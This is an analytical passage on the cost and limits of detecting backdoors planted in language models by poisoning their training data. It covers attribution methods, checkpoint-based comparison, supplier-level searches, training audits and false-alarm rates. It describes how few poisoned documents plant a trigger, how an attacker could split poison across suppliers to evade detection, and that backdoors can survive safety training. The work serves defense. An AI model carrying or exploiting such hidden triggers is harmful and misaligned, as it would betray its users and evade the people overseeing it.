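Storage is the other constraint. A defender who wants to trace many outputs can save every training example's gradient instead of recomputing it each time. If a method compresses each gradient to a 256 × 256 matrix per layer, with two bytes per number, storing the gradients for 3.8 million examples and 80 layers takes about 40 terabytes. *LoRIF* saves space by approximating each matrix as a product of much smaller ones. In the simplest case, two lists of 256 numbers replace the 65,536 numbers in each matrix, which reduces the total to 0.3 terabytes.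 The researchers used this approach on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Both the compression and the approximation lose some information.

*Daunce* avoids both the Hessian and the stored gradients but has to fine-tune many copies of the model. On CIFAR-10, the researchers fitted a curve to its linear datamodeling score as the number of copies *K* grew:

$$0.16\,\big(1 - e^{-0.085K}\big)$$

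On this curve, 27 copies reach 90% of the highest possible score, and further copies add little. Each copy needs only a short fine-tuning run on part of the data, so for a pretrained model, training all the copies takes far less compute than one pretraining run. For a defender who only fine-tunes, though, it could take many times the compute of the original job.

*STRIDE* attributed the outputs of a 1.38-billion-parameter model to its 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining data in 9.9 hours. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods, but their accuracy was low. TF-IDF, which only matches words, took 8.3 hours and had a linear datamodeling score of 0.09, so its predictions were barely related to the results of retraining.

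Researchers tend to check the estimates by retraining models much smaller than the largest ones on which the estimates can run. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the researchers traced the training data behind individual components of language models, such as single attention heads. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that running time grew roughly in proportion to model size. They did most of their retraining checks on models of at most 160 million parameters, because retraining larger ones would have taken too much compute. The paper therefore shows how fast the method runs on the larger models, but not how accurate it is on them.

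### A small model in place of the large one

Training a small model on a small random sample of the data would not reveal the backdoor to a defender, even if the same 250 documents can poison models of every size. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens takes about 1/470 of the computing of the 13-billion-parameter run, but those tokens are less than 5% of the full dataset. A random sample of that size would contain about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, far too few to plant the backdoor.

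The small model therefore has to train on all 260 billion tokens. This takes about 4.6% of the compute of the large run, or 9.2% for a pair of small models, one trained with the suspect data and one without. That is still little compute, but the evidence that the comparison would work is incomplete. Souly and colleagues trained their 600-million-parameter models on at most twice the recommended amount of data, or about 24 billion tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents still affect such a small model when they are mixed into ten times as much text.

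Some backdoors also don't show up right after pretraining. A model that has only learned to continue text will continue a harmful request with or without a trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor for harmful compliance becomes measurable only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. The defender would have to safety-train the small models too, and a small model might lack the ability that the backdoor exploits.

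### Restarting from a late checkpoint

A developer who saved checkpoints during training can resume from one of them and repeat only the rest of the run without the suspect data. This should work well if all of that data came after the checkpoint. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from checkpoints about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through its original run. In every case, the model learned to switch from English to German after about four fully poisoned batches, so a backdoor introduced late in training should show up in a comparison that starts from a late checkpoint.

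Poison scattered through the whole run is much harder to remove this way. After 90% of training, a model has seen about 225 of 250 scattered documents, so repeating the last tenth removes only about 25. To get down to 100 documents, the number that failed to plant a backdoor, the defender has to repeat the last 60% of training. With 500 scattered documents, the defender has to repeat the last 80%.

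Further training on clean data doesn't reliably turn a poisoned checkpoint into a clean reference. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of its training, then used clean data for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The attack success rate fell only slowly. The backdoor also became more precise, because the model soon stopped responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger.

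### Leaving out one source at a time

A defender with 50 data suppliers can retrain the model 50 times, leaving out one supplier each time, instead of millions of times, leaving out one document each time. If only one supplier is malicious and the defender has seen the backdoor operate, about six runs are enough. The first run leaves out 25 suppliers. If the backdoor disappears, the malicious supplier is among those 25; otherwise it is among the other 25. Each further run halves the number of suspects.

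Lin and colleagues found poison among 300,000 Amazon reviewers by grouping them, which is some evidence that groups preserve the effect. But the halving search fails if two suppliers each contribute 250 poisoned documents, because leaving out either one has no visible effect. The search can then wrongly identify an innocent company. An attacker who can register several websites or accounts could arrange this. Testing random subsets of suppliers can resolve such cases, but it takes more runs.

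### Checking a record of the training

All these shortcuts assume that the defender knows what the model trained on. An outside auditor has only the developer's word for it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer hand over a training record containing the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. The auditor then repeats a few segments of the training. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the reported checkpoints before and after a segment, and $\hat W_i$ the auditor's own result. The segment passes if

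$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\big)} < \varepsilon$$

The comparison measures the distance between the two results as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment. The threshold $\varepsilon$ has to allow for hardware noise.

An auditor who repeats three of 18 training segments, chosen at random, uses a sixth of the compute of the original run. If the developer secretly added data to nine segments, the auditor has a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, but if the developer added data to only one, the chance is one in six.

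Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that takes less compute and covers every segment. Models fit the text they have just seen slightly better than other text, and this advantage fades as training goes on. The auditor computes the loss on a sample of each segment's data at nearby checkpoints and checks that the advantage appears when it should according to the record. With a sample of 1%, this test and a check of the data order together take about 1.3% of the compute used for the training run, not counting any repeated segments.

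A dishonest developer could choose a data order or starting weights that lead to a model it wants to disguise. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, so that changing a single bit produces an unrelated order and different starting weights. This should also block the proven backdoors that depend on a trainer drawing the "random" weights from a secret distribution.

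In Choi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the loss test detected invented checkpoints and omitted data. It missed added data because the auditor can't test text that isn't in the record. Repeating the segment did reveal the additions, the smallest of which was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contain 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues say that their method does not address such small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

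It also doesn't detect poisoning by an outsider. If someone slipped poisoned web pages into the dataset, an honest developer's record will include them and still pass every test. The auditor does get a trustworthy list of the data, which other methods can then search.

### False alarms among millions of documents

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, and a defender runs it on ten million documents, 250 of them poisoned. It flags about 100,000 clean documents. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned ones, only one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. Reading every flagged document for one minute would take a person about 1,700 hours, close to a working year.

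Deleting everything the detector flagged removes only 1% of the data. The filter doesn't have to find every poisoned document, because an attack needs a nearly constant number of them to work. A detector that finds 60% of the poison leaves 100 of the 250 documents, which was too few for the attack to succeed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. An attacker can respond by planting more, and against 1,000 documents the detector would have to find 90% to leave the same 100.

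Tracing the attacker requires far better precision. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0025%. Tests on CIFAR-10 can't establish a rate that low, because it would produce only about one false alarm in 50,000 images. Even a detector that raised none could have a true rate of up to 0.006%, which would mean 600 false alarms among ten million documents.

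Tests of whole models have the same problem, with smaller numbers. If a model-sharing site screened the 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B that Zhong and Raghunathan counted, a false positive rate of 5% would put 150 honest developers under suspicion. Berta and colleagues note that an authority can choose its threshold by a different rule from theirs, so it could give more weight to avoiding false accusations.

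### Models in use

In all the successful detections described so far, researchers had planted the poison themselves, so the results don't show how often a comparison would find a real attack on a model that people use. Detecting the poisoning of Tay, one of the incidents that NIST lists, didn't require a reference model, because anyone could read the chatbot's tweets.

Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters training datasets. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, and well over a thousand times the share of poison in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. It is less clear how often such backdoors would reach users. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues inserted during pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning in a limited test, but earlier work at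 Anthropic found that backdoors in larger models can survive safety training.

OpenAI's public fine-tuning service accepted poisoned data in two of the experiments. Souly and colleagues used it to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the *Daunce* researchers used it to plant a refusal backdoor in newer models. Neither paper reports whether OpenAI noticed, and both teams poisoned only their own copies of the models.

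In 2025, Souly and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, still listed filtering data before training and detecting backdoors afterwards as future work. This suggests that developers had no settled standard for either.

The schemes for outside inspection are proposals. Choi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that claims about how companies train their models rest on trust and reputation. Their scheme would require a developer to show an auditor its data, weights and code, and the auditor would need hardware that could repeat parts of the training run. Berta and colleagues recommend mystery shopping, which they call unusual in this field. An authority would announce publicly that it tests services this way but hide its identity in each test. Their method cannot test a service that trains on the provider's private data, because the authority could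 not build the reference pool.

If developers never announce that a comparison has exposed a poisoned model, that is weak evidence that their models are clean. They may not be running such tests, or may be keeping the results private. Even regular testing could easily find nothing. If one model in 20 has a backdoor and the test catches half of these backdoors, the chance of finding none in 20 tested models is $0.975^{20}$, or about 60%.
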